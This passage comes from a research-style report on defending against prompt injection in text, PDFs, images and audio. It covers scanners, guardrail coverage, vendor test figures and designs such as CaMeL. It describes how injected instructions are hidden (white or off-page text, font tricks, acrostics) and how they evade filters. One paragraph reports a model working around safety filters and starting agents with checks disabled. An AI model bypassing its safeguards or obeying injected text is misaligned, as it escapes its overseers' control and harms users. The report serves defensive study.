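1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose that *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 70% for text and 30% for images, a gap of 40 percentage points. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is almost 100% for text and 94% for images, so most of the gap disappears. But if *p* is only 1% for images, the chance over eight attempts is about 8%, and converting the document to an image still protects the user. This calculation assumes independent attempts, which real attempts on one document aren't, but it shows why halving the success rate protects users much less than reducing it nearly to zero.

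Liu and colleagues chose the order of the commands in advance, using other documents, and didn't revise the commands after a failure, so the attacker in this experiment wasn't even adaptive.

### Reading a command without following it

A model might ignore a command in an image because it can't read the text. If that were the main reason, the protection would disappear as models got better at reading images, and models would already be missing legitimate text in users' documents as well. Liu and colleagues looked for evidence against this explanation in several ways.

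They first asked three models to copy out the injected command without obeying it and, separately, to identify the requested action. They compared these answers with how the models responded when a user asked an ordinary question about the same page. The results for images containing the command to add a line were as follows.

| Model | Copied the command correctly | Identified the request | Followed it |
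|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91% | 91% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano | 52% | 64% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67% | 7% | 0% |

Gemini understood most of the commands it didn't follow, and GPT-5-nano understood more than half and followed none. Qwen's score of 7% doesn't prove that it failed to understand the commands. It scored only 9% on the same test with text, where it followed the command 73% of the time. The test also required the model to reproduce the attacker's exact words, which a model could fail to do even if it understood the command.

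A second experiment used OCR to turn Qwen's page images back into text. Qwen followed the command in 71% of cases with the original text, 42% with the OCR text and 1% with the images. The OCR text contained recognition errors, so misreading may explain some of the drop from 71% to 42%. It can't explain the drop to 1%, because Qwen followed the command far more often with the OCR text, despite its errors, than with the images.

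The third experiment kept the page the same and changed the user's message. When the user allowed the model to follow the page's command but didn't repeat it, Gemini followed the command every time. Qwen followed it much more often than when the user forbade it, and GPT-5-nano somewhat more often. The models must have been able to read the commands they followed, since the user hadn't told them what the commands were.

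Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the modality gap is largely about authority. They don't rule out reading errors in some cases, and GPT-5-nano's weaker response to permission suggests it had some trouble reading images. Zhao and colleagues' image-scaling attacks fit the same pattern, since the targeted agents reported many hidden instructions that they didn't act on.

Liu and colleagues also examined where Qwen stores a command while processing a document. When they stopped the rest of the model from using the part of the input that held a text command, Qwen no longer followed it. When the command was in an image, blocking the part that held it reduced the success rate for adding a line only from 53% to 47%, and they had to block the whole page to bring the rate to zero. The image encoder had spread the command into the model's representation of other parts of the page.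 At least for Qwen, a defense that blanks out a suspicious patch would therefore have to do so before the encoder processes the image.

### Why images can be both weaker and more dangerous

An attack usually has to get past both a filter and the model, and images affect the two differently. This explains why these results seem to conflict with the view, held by many security researchers, that images are an especially dangerous way to deliver an attack.

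Text filters can't read images. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (August 2026) tested guardrail classifiers on the same harmful content presented as text and as an image. Two text-only classifiers caught 100% and 81% of the text versions and none of the images. A third, which could also read images, caught 99% of both.

Models, by contrast, tend to comply less with harmful requests when they arrive as images. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models 1,000 harmful requests as both text and images, with the filters around the three commercial models switched off. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the text requests and at most 8% of the images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 47% and 22%. Qwen3-VL-4B was equally vulnerable to both, and Mistral-Large-3 nearly so. These were jailbreaks, not third-party injections, and the user told the model to follow the image, so the figures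 don't measure how well turning a document into an image protects against injection. The gap between text and images does vary as much between models here as it does for injected commands.

Some earlier jailbreak studies found the opposite, with models accepting requests in pictures that they had refused as text. Zhang and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by arguing that models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones mainly from text, so both behaviors may be weaker for pictures. Which weakness matters more depends on the request. A plainly malicious command may work better as an image because it no longer triggers a refusal, which would explain why DeepKeep's InkJect and the Ghostcommit attack gained from moving their commands into pictures. A command that looks harmless would not have been refused as text, so putting it in an image only makes the model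 less likely to follow it.

An attack's chance of success is the chance that it gets past the filter multiplied by the chance that the model then obeys it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a filter stops 90% of text attacks and no image attacks, and that the model obeys 50% of the text attacks that reach it and 10% of the image attacks. Text attacks then succeed 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5) and image attacks 10% (1 × 0.1). Without the filter, text attacks would succeed 50% of the time and image attacks still 10%. An attacker can therefore do better with images when a product filters text, even if text works better against the model alone.

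This also suggests running a text filter before turning a document into an image. An application that does the conversion itself already has the text to filter. If it converted the document first and relied on a text filter afterwards, it would lose the filter's protection. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding Pictionary to existing defences, but leave tests of such combinations to future work.

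### Documents that are already pictures

Rendering documents as images doesn't stop attacks that arrive as images. A photograph, scanned contract or screenshot is already in the form the defence would produce, so rendering it again leaves the attacker's words in place. Zhang and colleagues say that Pictionary offers no protection in these cases.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes computer-use agents that see only a screenshot at each step, without the page's text or a list of its buttons. Such an agent already misses text that the page doesn't display, and it may give the user's typed request more weight than words on the screen. But a stranger's text already reaches it as an image, so its developers have no weaker channel to move that text to. The agent also needs to act on what it sees in images, and Zhang and colleagues expect training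 for that to narrow the gap.

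## Can scanners recognise an injected file in every format?

A company can scan each file and block suspicious ones before a model reads them, instead of converting every file. Scanners can recognise many injected PDFs and web pages, but their coverage of images is patchy, and the documentation of the main commercial products lists no check for injected instructions in audio or video.

### What a scanner can inspect

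A scanner can examine what the text says, how the file is built, or whether the displayed text matches the text that software extracts.

| What the scanner examines | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Text that reads like a command to an AI system | False facts, commands that read like ordinary requests, and whether a person could see the text |
| File structure | Known ways of hiding or replacing text | Commands in plain view, and hiding methods that no rule covers |
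| Match between displayed and extracted text | Hidden or altered text, however the attacker hid it | Commands in plain view, including words in a photograph |

Scanners that check only wording raise false alarms on text about prompt injection. Murray (2025) points out that his own paper, *PhantomLint*, prints many injected prompts for readers to see, so a text classifier would probably flag it. Such scanners can also miss attacks. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like a request to a colleague.

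Scanners can't use a file's structure to recognise an injection if the attacker doesn't hide anything. Microsoft (2025) notes that indirect prompt injection needs no special file format and that even a plain text file can carry it. Such a file has no layers, fonts or coordinates for a scanner to examine. Comparing the displayed and extracted text doesn't help either, because they match.

Many guardrails check a document only after other software has extracted its text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue in *CrackedPDFs* that this discards the best evidence. Suppose a CV contains the sentence "This candidate is an excellent match for the role." In the applicant's cover paragraph it is ordinary boasting, but in white letters below the edge of the page it is almost certainly an attempt to influence software. Extraction produces the same string in both cases, without the colour, position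 or font that distinguish them. A classifier that runs afterwards can assess only the words, which are harmless here.

### Combining structure and wording

CrackedPDFs, published in July 2026, measures how useful that evidence is. It contains 29,322 computer-generated PDFs based on 4,983 one-page documents, such as course handouts, memos, forms and invoices. A third of the files contain a hidden instruction. The others are harmless, and many are matched to an injected file made from the same document, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a template. The detectors only had to label each file as injected or harmless. No chatbot read the files, so the results don't show whether a model would have followed the hidden instructions.

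Three measures describe a detector's performance:

- **Recall** is the share of injected files that the detector flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged files that really are injected.
- **F1** combines them: F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 only if the detector catches every injected file without a single false alarm.

The best detector used both the PDF's structure and its extracted text. On 2,919 files held out of its training, it caught 971 of the 973 injected ones and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. Its recall was 99.8%, its precision 92.6% and its F1 score 0.960.

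| Detector | F1 on the 2,919 held-out files |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the extracted text | 1.000, but failed the check for shortcuts |
| Structure and text combined | 0.960 |
| Structure only, decision trees | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Structure only, logistic regression | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard, on extracted text | 0.390 |

Because a third of the files were injected, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.500. The logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was therefore almost worthless. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, scored even lower because it caught only 25.2% of the injected files. It is still more useful than a detector that flags everything, which gives no information, because the published figures imply that about 86% of the files it flagged were injected.

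The perfect score in the first row is misleading. Thienpreecha and Subramanian had wrapped each hidden instruction in a fixed marker to confirm that it had ended up in its file. When they examined which words the word-frequency model relied on, they found pieces of this marker and other phrases from their own generating software. The model had learned to recognise text that a real attacker would have no reason to include. The researchers removed this text from the combined detector's input and didn't count the perfect score as evidence.

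They also tested the combined detector on the matched files. In all 973 pairs, it gave the injected file a higher score than its harmless partner. A working filter, however, has no partner file for comparison and must classify each file on its own. When the detector did this, it classified 95.9% of the paired files correctly, making about 80 errors in 1,946. Nearly all of its 78 false alarms must therefore have been on the harmless partners, and it flagged about 8% of them.

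Unfamiliar hiding methods were harder to detect. In one test, the researchers trained the detector without any acrostic attacks, which spell out the message using selected letters of other text. The detector then ranked the injected file above its partner in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that their results don't establish how well the detector would work on real PDFs, scanned documents, files from other generators or attacks designed to evade it. Injected files would also be much rarer in real use. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 PDFs a company receives are injected and that the detector's error rates stay the same. It would catch essentially all ten, but also flag about 400 harmless files, so only about one warning in 40 would be correct. Although the F1 of 0.960 is good evidence that hidden instructions leave traces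 in a PDF, it doesn't reliably predict how the detector would perform in an office.

### Comparing the page with its text

PhantomLint, which Murray released in August 2025, compares what a person sees with what software extracts. It first searches the text extracted from a PDF or web page for passages that resemble any of a short list of typical injected prompts. When it finds one, it renders the part of the page where the passage should be as an image and runs OCR on it. If the suspicious words are missing from the image, it reports a hidden prompt.

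PhantomLint draws only a small area of the page because the same words could be visible elsewhere on it. OCR sometimes reads nearly white letters that a person would miss, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before trying to read them.

This method needs no list of hiding techniques, which is its main advantage over a structural scanner. Murray tested it on 3,402 documents.

| Documents | Result |
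|---|---|
| 26 test files with prompts hidden in various ways | Found the prompt in all 26 |
| 113 real documents with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and research papers | Found at least part of the prompt in all 113 |
| 6 real documents with visible prompts | Flagged none |
| 3,257 papers accepted by the ICML 2025 conference | Flagged 3, all false alarms |

The false-alarm rate on the conference papers was about 0.092%. OCR errors caused all three false alarms, two on letters from outside the English alphabet and one on text the authors had deliberately set very small.

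The perfect detection rate doesn't show how often PhantomLint would recognise an unfamiliar prompt. Murray started with papers that another researcher had already identified, then found more documents by searching Google for phrases known to appear in hidden prompts. Some of those phrases closely match PhantomLint's own list. The test therefore shows only that PhantomLint can tell whether a familiar prompt is hidden.

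The results for the conference papers are similarly uncertain. Murray chose ICML's accepted papers because the organisers had found hidden prompts in a few of them, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the prompts before the conference posted the final versions, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

PhantomLint compares only passages that look like commands, so it would ignore a hidden false price or diagnosis. Comparing all the text could catch such content substitution, but it would take longer and OCR errors could cause many more false alarms. PhantomLint already takes an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. ScaleGuard makes a similar comparison for pictures.

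### A faster scanner and its false alarms

Liu and Ming built a scanner that examines a PDF's structure without drawing the pages. It looks for features that could make the extracted text differ from what appears on the page, such as replacement text, letters marked as invisible, and fonts without a reliable character table. It doesn't look for particular words, so it can flag a false claim as easily as a command.

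It is much faster than rendering the pages and running OCR. On 4,722 academic papers, it took less than 0.3 seconds per file on average, while rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds per file on the same computer.

Liu and Ming's scanner and one from an open-source toolkit for creating and detecting injected PDFs each mostly found the techniques their designers had anticipated. Liu and Ming's scanner recognised all 25 mismatches in their catalogue, but they had written its rules for those mismatches. The toolkit's seven sample files were a better test of its limits. It flagged five, missing one that used metadata and one that used invisible Unicode characters, neither of which it was designed to find. The toolkit's scanner recognised only six of the 25 mismatches, all of them hidden text.

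Liu and Ming also ran their scanner on the academic papers and on 5,000 PDFs from the web to see how often it flagged ordinary files.

| Type of mismatch | Web PDFs flagged | Academic papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Declared text overrides the visible text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The scanner rarely flagged ordinary files for false declarations or hidden text, the two types most useful to an attacker. But it flagged 6.81% of academic papers for font decoding and classed all these warnings as high confidence. This happened because many researchers write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system whose tools often embed fonts without the table that matches shapes to characters. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the flagged papers, chosen at random, and found nothing malicious.

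Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 harmless papers and the scanner flags them at the same rate. The number of font warnings would be

10,000 × 0.0681 = 681

If the publisher rejected flagged papers automatically, it would turn away 681 innocent authors. If an editor spent two minutes on each, the checks would take almost 23 hours.

Liu and Ming therefore recommend using the scanner to choose files for a closer look, not to block them. The publisher could render the pages of the 681 flagged papers, run OCR and compare the result with the extracted text. At the speeds they measured, scanning all 10,000 papers and then checking those 681 would take less than five hours of computing, against about 56 hours to run OCR on everything. This seems a sensible use of a fast but imprecise tool, although a paper that the scanner wrongly clears never gets the slower check.

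### Which formats guardrail products inspect

Several large technology companies offer guardrail classifiers that developers can place in front of a model. Those that screen images may look only for harmful content, such as violence or nudity, and ignore written instructions to the model. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes image analysis that covers sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, while Prompt Shields, the feature that detects prompt attacks, scans text.

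The image filter in Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails covers prompt attacks when customers run it in Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt or Tokyo, according to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Block harmful images with content filters*. In other regions, including London, Ireland and Mumbai, a preview version covers only hate, insults, sexual content and violence.

The table below leaves out screening for harmful content and shows only what each product inspects for prompt injection.

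| Product | Text | Documents | Images | Audio and video | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Yes | Text of up to five, 10,000 characters in total per request | None listed | None listed | Undated documentation |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Yes | No separate document type listed | PNG and JPEG, in four regions | None listed | Undated documentation; image filter released in March 2025 |
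| Google Model Armor | Yes | PDF, CSV, plain text, Word, PowerPoint and Excel | JPEG, PNG and BMP, for "embedded threats" | Not supported | Undated documentation |
| Meta PromptGuard | Yes | Only text that other software has extracted | No, text classifier | No, text classifier | July 2026 study |

Microsoft, Amazon and Google don't date these pages, so it is hard to tell when a limit took effect. The date for Amazon's image filter comes from AWS's announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025). The row for Meta is based on CrackedPDFs, which cites two versions of PromptGuard but doesn't make clear which one it tested.

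The Google entry for images is also less certain than the one for documents. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists prompt injection as something the product looks for in documents. For images, it lists sensitive information, policy violations and the broader term "embedded threats".

A scanner can have a "yes" in the table for a format and still leave much of it unchecked. Model Armor accepts PDFs and images, but it doesn't screen images inside files. If a supplier sends a scanned contract as a PDF, Model Armor would have no text to check unless the scanning software had added a text layer, because the words would otherwise exist only in the page images. A model that receives images of the pages could still read those words. Model Armor also doesn't screen an image sent with text in the same request, which is how people usually send images to a chatbot.

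What Model Armor scans also depends on how an application connects to it. Google Cloud explains that Model Armor's direct interface accepts text, documents and images. When developers use Model Armor through other Google services, it scans only text, except in Gemini Enterprise, where it also scans documents. A company that uses Model Armor may therefore not be checking uploaded files. The direct interface only reports what it finds, so the developer has to write the code that blocks the request.

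Amazon's image filter is off by default and evaluates only the first 100 words of text in a picture. A page of a contract often contains several hundred words, so a company that turned its documents into page images to protect the model would leave most of the text unchecked by this filter. AWS's sample code turns on image screening for hate, insults, sexual content and violence but screens only text for prompt attacks, so a developer who copied it unchanged would not be screening images for injected instructions.

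Amazon's filter may be meant to catch only direct injection, in which a user tries to override the developer. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as user prompts, and its examples are of this kind. For some types of request, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks at all unless developers mark which part of the input came from the user. It may well recognise a stranger's command in a document if the developer marks the document as user input, but a company should test this before relying on it.

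AWS's *GuardrailContentBlock* lists only text and images as content that a guardrail evaluates, with no separate category for documents. Another Amazon interface, which lets developers run individual checks, accepts only text, although AWS's *Concepts* mentions that images and documents could be added. A developer who extracts a PDF's text so that Amazon's tools can check it loses the structural evidence that made the combined detector in CrackedPDFs work.

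Microsoft's Prompt Shields treats documents as a separate source of attacks. It checks both the user's input and what tools return for instructions from third parties, so it can examine an email or web page that an agent retrieves. Each request is limited to 10,000 characters, which is only a few pages, so a developer has to split a long report across several requests. An instruction that falls across a split might look harmless in both halves.

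Scanners wouldn't necessarily detect injections reliably even in a format they fully covered. Nasr and colleagues usually got past Model Armor with text, the format all these products handle best.

A developer could send a transcript of an audio file to a text classifier. The classifier could catch a spoken command but might miss an altered recording like those in AudioHijack.

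## Can any defence cover every format a chatbot accepts?

Every defence described so far leaves some format uncovered. For example, turning documents into pictures doesn't stop instructions hidden in a photograph, and the main commercial scanners list no check for injected instructions in recordings. Even a gap that affects few files can matter a great deal, because the attacker chooses what to send.

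### The weakest format

Suppose that a chatbot accepts text, PDFs, web pages, images and audio. An attack succeeds 30% of the time in audio and 1% of the time in each of the other formats. The average attack success rate is

(4 × 1% + 30%) ÷ 5 = 6.8%

A company that weighted the average by ordinary use might report an even lower figure, about 1.3% if one upload in a hundred were a recording. But an attacker who knows that audio is the weak point will send a recording and succeed 30% of the time. Reducing the other four rates to zero would lower both averages without changing this attacker's success rate.

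Someone who doesn't know which format is weakest could send the same instruction once in each. If the five attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.70 ≈ 33%

The five attempts are probably not independent, because the same model and safeguards handle all five files. A model that recognises an instruction as suspicious in a PDF may well recognise it in a recording. This hardly matters in this example, because the chance that at least one file succeeds must lie between 30%, the chance for the recording alone, and 34%, the sum of the five chances. It matters much more if the attacker sends five recordings. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 83% of the time, but if whatever stopped one recording also stopped the rest, the chance would stay at 30%.

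Some attackers can't choose the format, such as an author submitting to a conference that accepts only PDFs. For attackers who can choose, the highest attack success rate in any format matters most, and published results seldom include it.

AI companies usually report results by "surface", the setting in which a model works, such as writing code or browsing the web, and a single model's results can differ widely between surfaces. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, found no successful attacks in coding. In computer use, where the model operates a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. When attackers had 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

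### Training models to rank their instructions

A defence can avoid the problem of weak formats if it depends on an instruction's source rather than its format. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed such a defence, called the instruction hierarchy. It ranks the developer's system policy highest, then the user's messages, then anything from a document or tool. Developers train the model on examples in which these sources conflict, and teach it to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there. If the instructions are compatible, the model may follow both.

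A model trained this way should treat an instruction in a supplier's PDF as part of the text to summarise. It should do the same with an instruction in a photograph or voice message, even one hidden by a method nobody has thought of yet.

The instruction hierarchy is a learned tendency, and a model may have learned it better for some formats than for others. DeepKeep's InkJect attack worked on four models that would have refused the same commands in ordinary text. Most models in the studies of rendering, by contrast, obeyed commands in text more readily than commands in pictures. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can also imitate the written markers that separate trusted from untrusted text. They describe their own defence, Pictionary, as an instruction hierarchy built from the input channels. It always shows the model untrusted text as a picture, so the model can't mistake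 that text for the user's typed request. This only works for content that the application can convert to a picture.

The hierarchy also applies only to instructions. A false price in a contract isn't an instruction, so it doesn't conflict with the user's request.

### Anthropic's figures

The most detailed company figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report published on 1 September that covers the model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2. The prompt-injection tests measured whether the model did what an attacker wanted, such as sending out private data. They don't isolate the effect of the instruction hierarchy, because a finished model has had many kinds of training.

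The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks that had worked well in public competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. After 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the strongest rival model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is an average across settings, with rates of 0.0% in tool use, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use, so an attacker who could choose the setting would succeed about four times as often as the average.

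In other tests, attackers either adapted to the scenarios or used attacks developed against older Claude models. The safeguards in the table are detectors that inspect what tools return before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a classifier also blocked actions that looked dangerous.

| Setting (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | Attempts that succeeded without these safeguards | With them | Scenarios broken at least once with them |
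|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, but only 10 in the browser. The browser attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and not adapted to Fable 5.1, so their zero success rate is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears.

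The high rates in coding come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic uses to answer requests that a misuse filter flags as possible hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of the requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were on that model. Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests that it answered itself, but it might not have resisted the others, since the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. Still, the result shows that the weak point needn't be a format, because here a safeguard against misuse sent requests to a model that was easier to attack through prompt injection.

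Anthropic doesn't report results by file format. Its browser test gives one combined figure for attacks that the model saw in screenshots and attacks that it read as page text. None of the tests gives a separate rate for PDFs, office files or sound, or measures whether a model repeats a false statement hidden from the user.

### OpenAI's and Google's figures

OpenAI updated its system card for the GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the largest model, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against the fastest model, Luna.

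Sol's rate was about 75 times higher for indirect attacks than for direct ones, though the ratio isn't exact because the tests differ. The indirect figure is more relevant to uploaded files. It covers instructions that a model finds through its tools, which could come from emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories or the tools themselves. The rate for one of these sources could be much higher than the 3.77% average.

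Results for Sol from June suggest that a defence might cover every format. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness with connectors, which link a chatbot to services such as email, but 0.910 with function calling, which lets a chatbot use tools that a developer has defined.

Google has published less in its system cards. VentureBeat compared the four big American developers' safety documents in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests on four surfaces, OpenAI on one, and Google on none for its Gemini 3 models. Meta reported results from AgentDojo, the simulated environment used in many of the studies described earlier. Google's researchers have since tested Gemini 4 Argon with teams of attacking agents, but they put all their attacks in tool output, so their results don't compare formats either.

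A customer therefore can't use the companies' figures to find the weakest format. Academic studies do compare formats, but usually only two at a time and often on older models.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Other defences assume that some attacks will succeed and try to limit the damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended this approach in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Copilot was in this position in the EchoLeak attack, because it could open company files that the stranger who sent the email couldn't.

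Programmers can usually fix a confused-deputy vulnerability, but David C argues that they can't completely fix it in a language model, so they should design the system as if the attacker could directly use every tool the model can. If that would be unacceptable, the model has too many tools. Security engineers call this least privilege. It works regardless of format, because an assistant that can't send money can't be tricked into sending it, whether the attack arrives in a PDF, an image or an audio file.

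Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at a simple version of the rule in an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do. This would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot couldn't have combined the email with internal files.

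The rule would also have stopped an employee from asking Copilot to answer a customer's email using the contract in the company's files, the kind of work people buy such assistants for. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A company can reduce these limits by splitting the work between several assistants, each with few permissions, but some tasks need a stranger's text and private data together.

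Asking the user to confirm each sensitive action keeps the assistant more useful, but people who have to approve dozens of harmless actions a day will stop reading the requests. Anthropic has moved away from frequent confirmation in its coding agent, Claude Code, which now defaults to "auto mode". In this mode, detectors inspect incoming content and a classifier blocks actions it flags as dangerous, so an attacker has to get past both. The classifier can still make mistakes, and David C recommends putting more trust in ordinary program code that enforces fixed limits.

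The model must not be able to bypass those limits. While monitoring its staff's use of the new model, Anthropic found rare cases in which it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with the checks switched off. These were fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. The model was trying to finish the user's task and no attacker was involved, but an attacker could inject an instruction to do the same thing.

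### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL is the best-known attempt to guarantee limits on what a deceived model can do without taking away its tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work between two language models and ordinary software, so that the model that plans the actions never reads untrusted text.

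Suppose that a user asks an assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment. It doesn't see the invoice.
2. An interpreter, the ordinary software that runs this program, fetches the invoice.
3. A quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the account number and amount. It has no access to any tools.
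4. The interpreter records that both values came from the supplier's invoice. Anything calculated from them keeps this label.
5. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks the company's policy. If the policy allows payments only to approved accounts and this account isn't one of them, the interpreter blocks the payment.

An instruction in the invoice to forward the user's mailbox would reach only the quarantined model, which can't send email. The program also has no step for forwarding anything, and nothing in the invoice can add one. This holds whether the instruction is in white text, a picture or a recording, provided the system labels the whole file as untrusted.

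*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of users' tasks. In their revised CaMeL paper, Debenedetti and colleagues put that share at 77%, against 84% for an undefended system. That reduction seems acceptable for an assistant that handles payments, though users would probably notice it. AgentDojo's attacks arrive as text, so the case for CaMeL in other formats rests on its design rather than these results.

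That comparison leaves out other drawbacks. Somebody has to write a policy for every sensitive tool, and a policy that is too loose lets attacks through, while one that is too strict blocks legitimate work. The planning model also has to choose the steps before the file has been read. That works for a payment, but not for a request to "deal with whatever this email asks for", where the right steps depend on the email. Agents that work from screenshots have a similar problem, because the next click often depends on what is on the screen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that designs of this kind can give stronger guarantees than their own, sometimes provable ones, but consider them a lot of work to build and integrate.

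### Later work on CaMeL

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) examined what a company would need to use the design. It found a weakness in the restricted form of Python in which the privileged model writes its programs. In Python, many things are settled only while a program is running, such as what type of value a name refers to, and an error can send the program down a different path, so it is hard to prove in advance where information will flow. A stricter language could allow this to be checked before the program runs, as FlowCaml, an older research language, already does.

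The same paper compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which confines a program to certain files and network connections. If a sandbox allows email, an attacker can still use an injected instruction to send out confidential data in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL can allow the email but block the data, because it checks where the values in each tool call came from. It also works without access to the model's internals, so a company could use it with a commercial model that it can't retrain.

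*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) draws a distinction that helps to explain what CaMeL protects. Control-flow attacks make an agent do a different task, while data-flow attacks leave the task unchanged but give the agent false data to do it with. In the invoice example, forwarding the mailbox would be a control-flow attack, and replacing the account number would be a data-flow attack.

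CaMeL's separation of planning from reading stops the forwarding but not the payment to the false account, because the plan is to pay whatever account is on the invoice. Only the policy can block that payment, by limiting payments to approved accounts. If the company often pays new suppliers and can't keep such a list, a person has to make the decision and notice that the account number differs from the one on the page.

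The benchmark's developers also borrowed the separation to build a monitor, in which one part reads untrusted content and another decides whether the agent is being misused. They didn't include the monitor in their main comparison.

### Why a false summary still gets through

A company can forbid an assistant to make payments, but it can't forbid it to answer the user. This leaves content substitution largely untouched.

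Suppose a contract displays a price of $10,000 but stores $16,000 in its underlying text, and the user asks for a summary. Under CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program to open the contract, summarise it and show the result. The quarantined model reads the stored text and reports $16,000. The interpreter records that the figure came from the contract. Because the user asked for the contract's contents, no policy blocks the answer, and the user gets the wrong price even though every component worked correctly.

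Least privilege doesn't help either, because the attack works even if the assistant can only read the file. Asking the user for confirmation wouldn't help unless they checked the summary against the page, which would defeat most of the purpose of requesting a summary.

The harm may come later, outside the system, where stricter controls on the AI would not prevent it. An employee who believes a false summary might approve the wrong payment by hand, using permissions that nobody thought to restrict because they belong to a person. In a hospital, a doctor might act on a false description of a scan.

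The quarantined model can't use tools, but commands that only change what it says can have the same effect as they would without the quarantine. The model reads the document and writes the summary, so it may obey an instruction to praise a product or leave out a warning.

Preventing this requires checking the content itself, such as by rendering the page or comparing it with the extracted text. These checks against false summaries have to be built separately for each format, and they don't catch a falsehood that is visible to everyone. Limits on actions can cover every format, but they prevent only some kinds of harm. Even a company that combines the two will have gaps wherever it accepts a format that nothing can check.

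### Solved or contained?

Specialists disagree about whether prompt injection can be eliminated. David C is pessimistic because, in his view, language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps commands and data apart in a database. Training, detection and markers around untrusted text are all attempts to add a distinction that the model doesn't inherently make. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases, can be. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it.

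David C also fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, now that companies are adding language models to most of their software. Attackers had known about SQL injection since the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins.

Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That December, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

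The main reply is that models have improved a great deal since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* mentions OpenAI's statement to show how surprising Anthropic's newer results were. In those results, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Better safeguards have also helped older models. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 alone, but in 2.0% against the older Sonnet 4 with improved safeguards.

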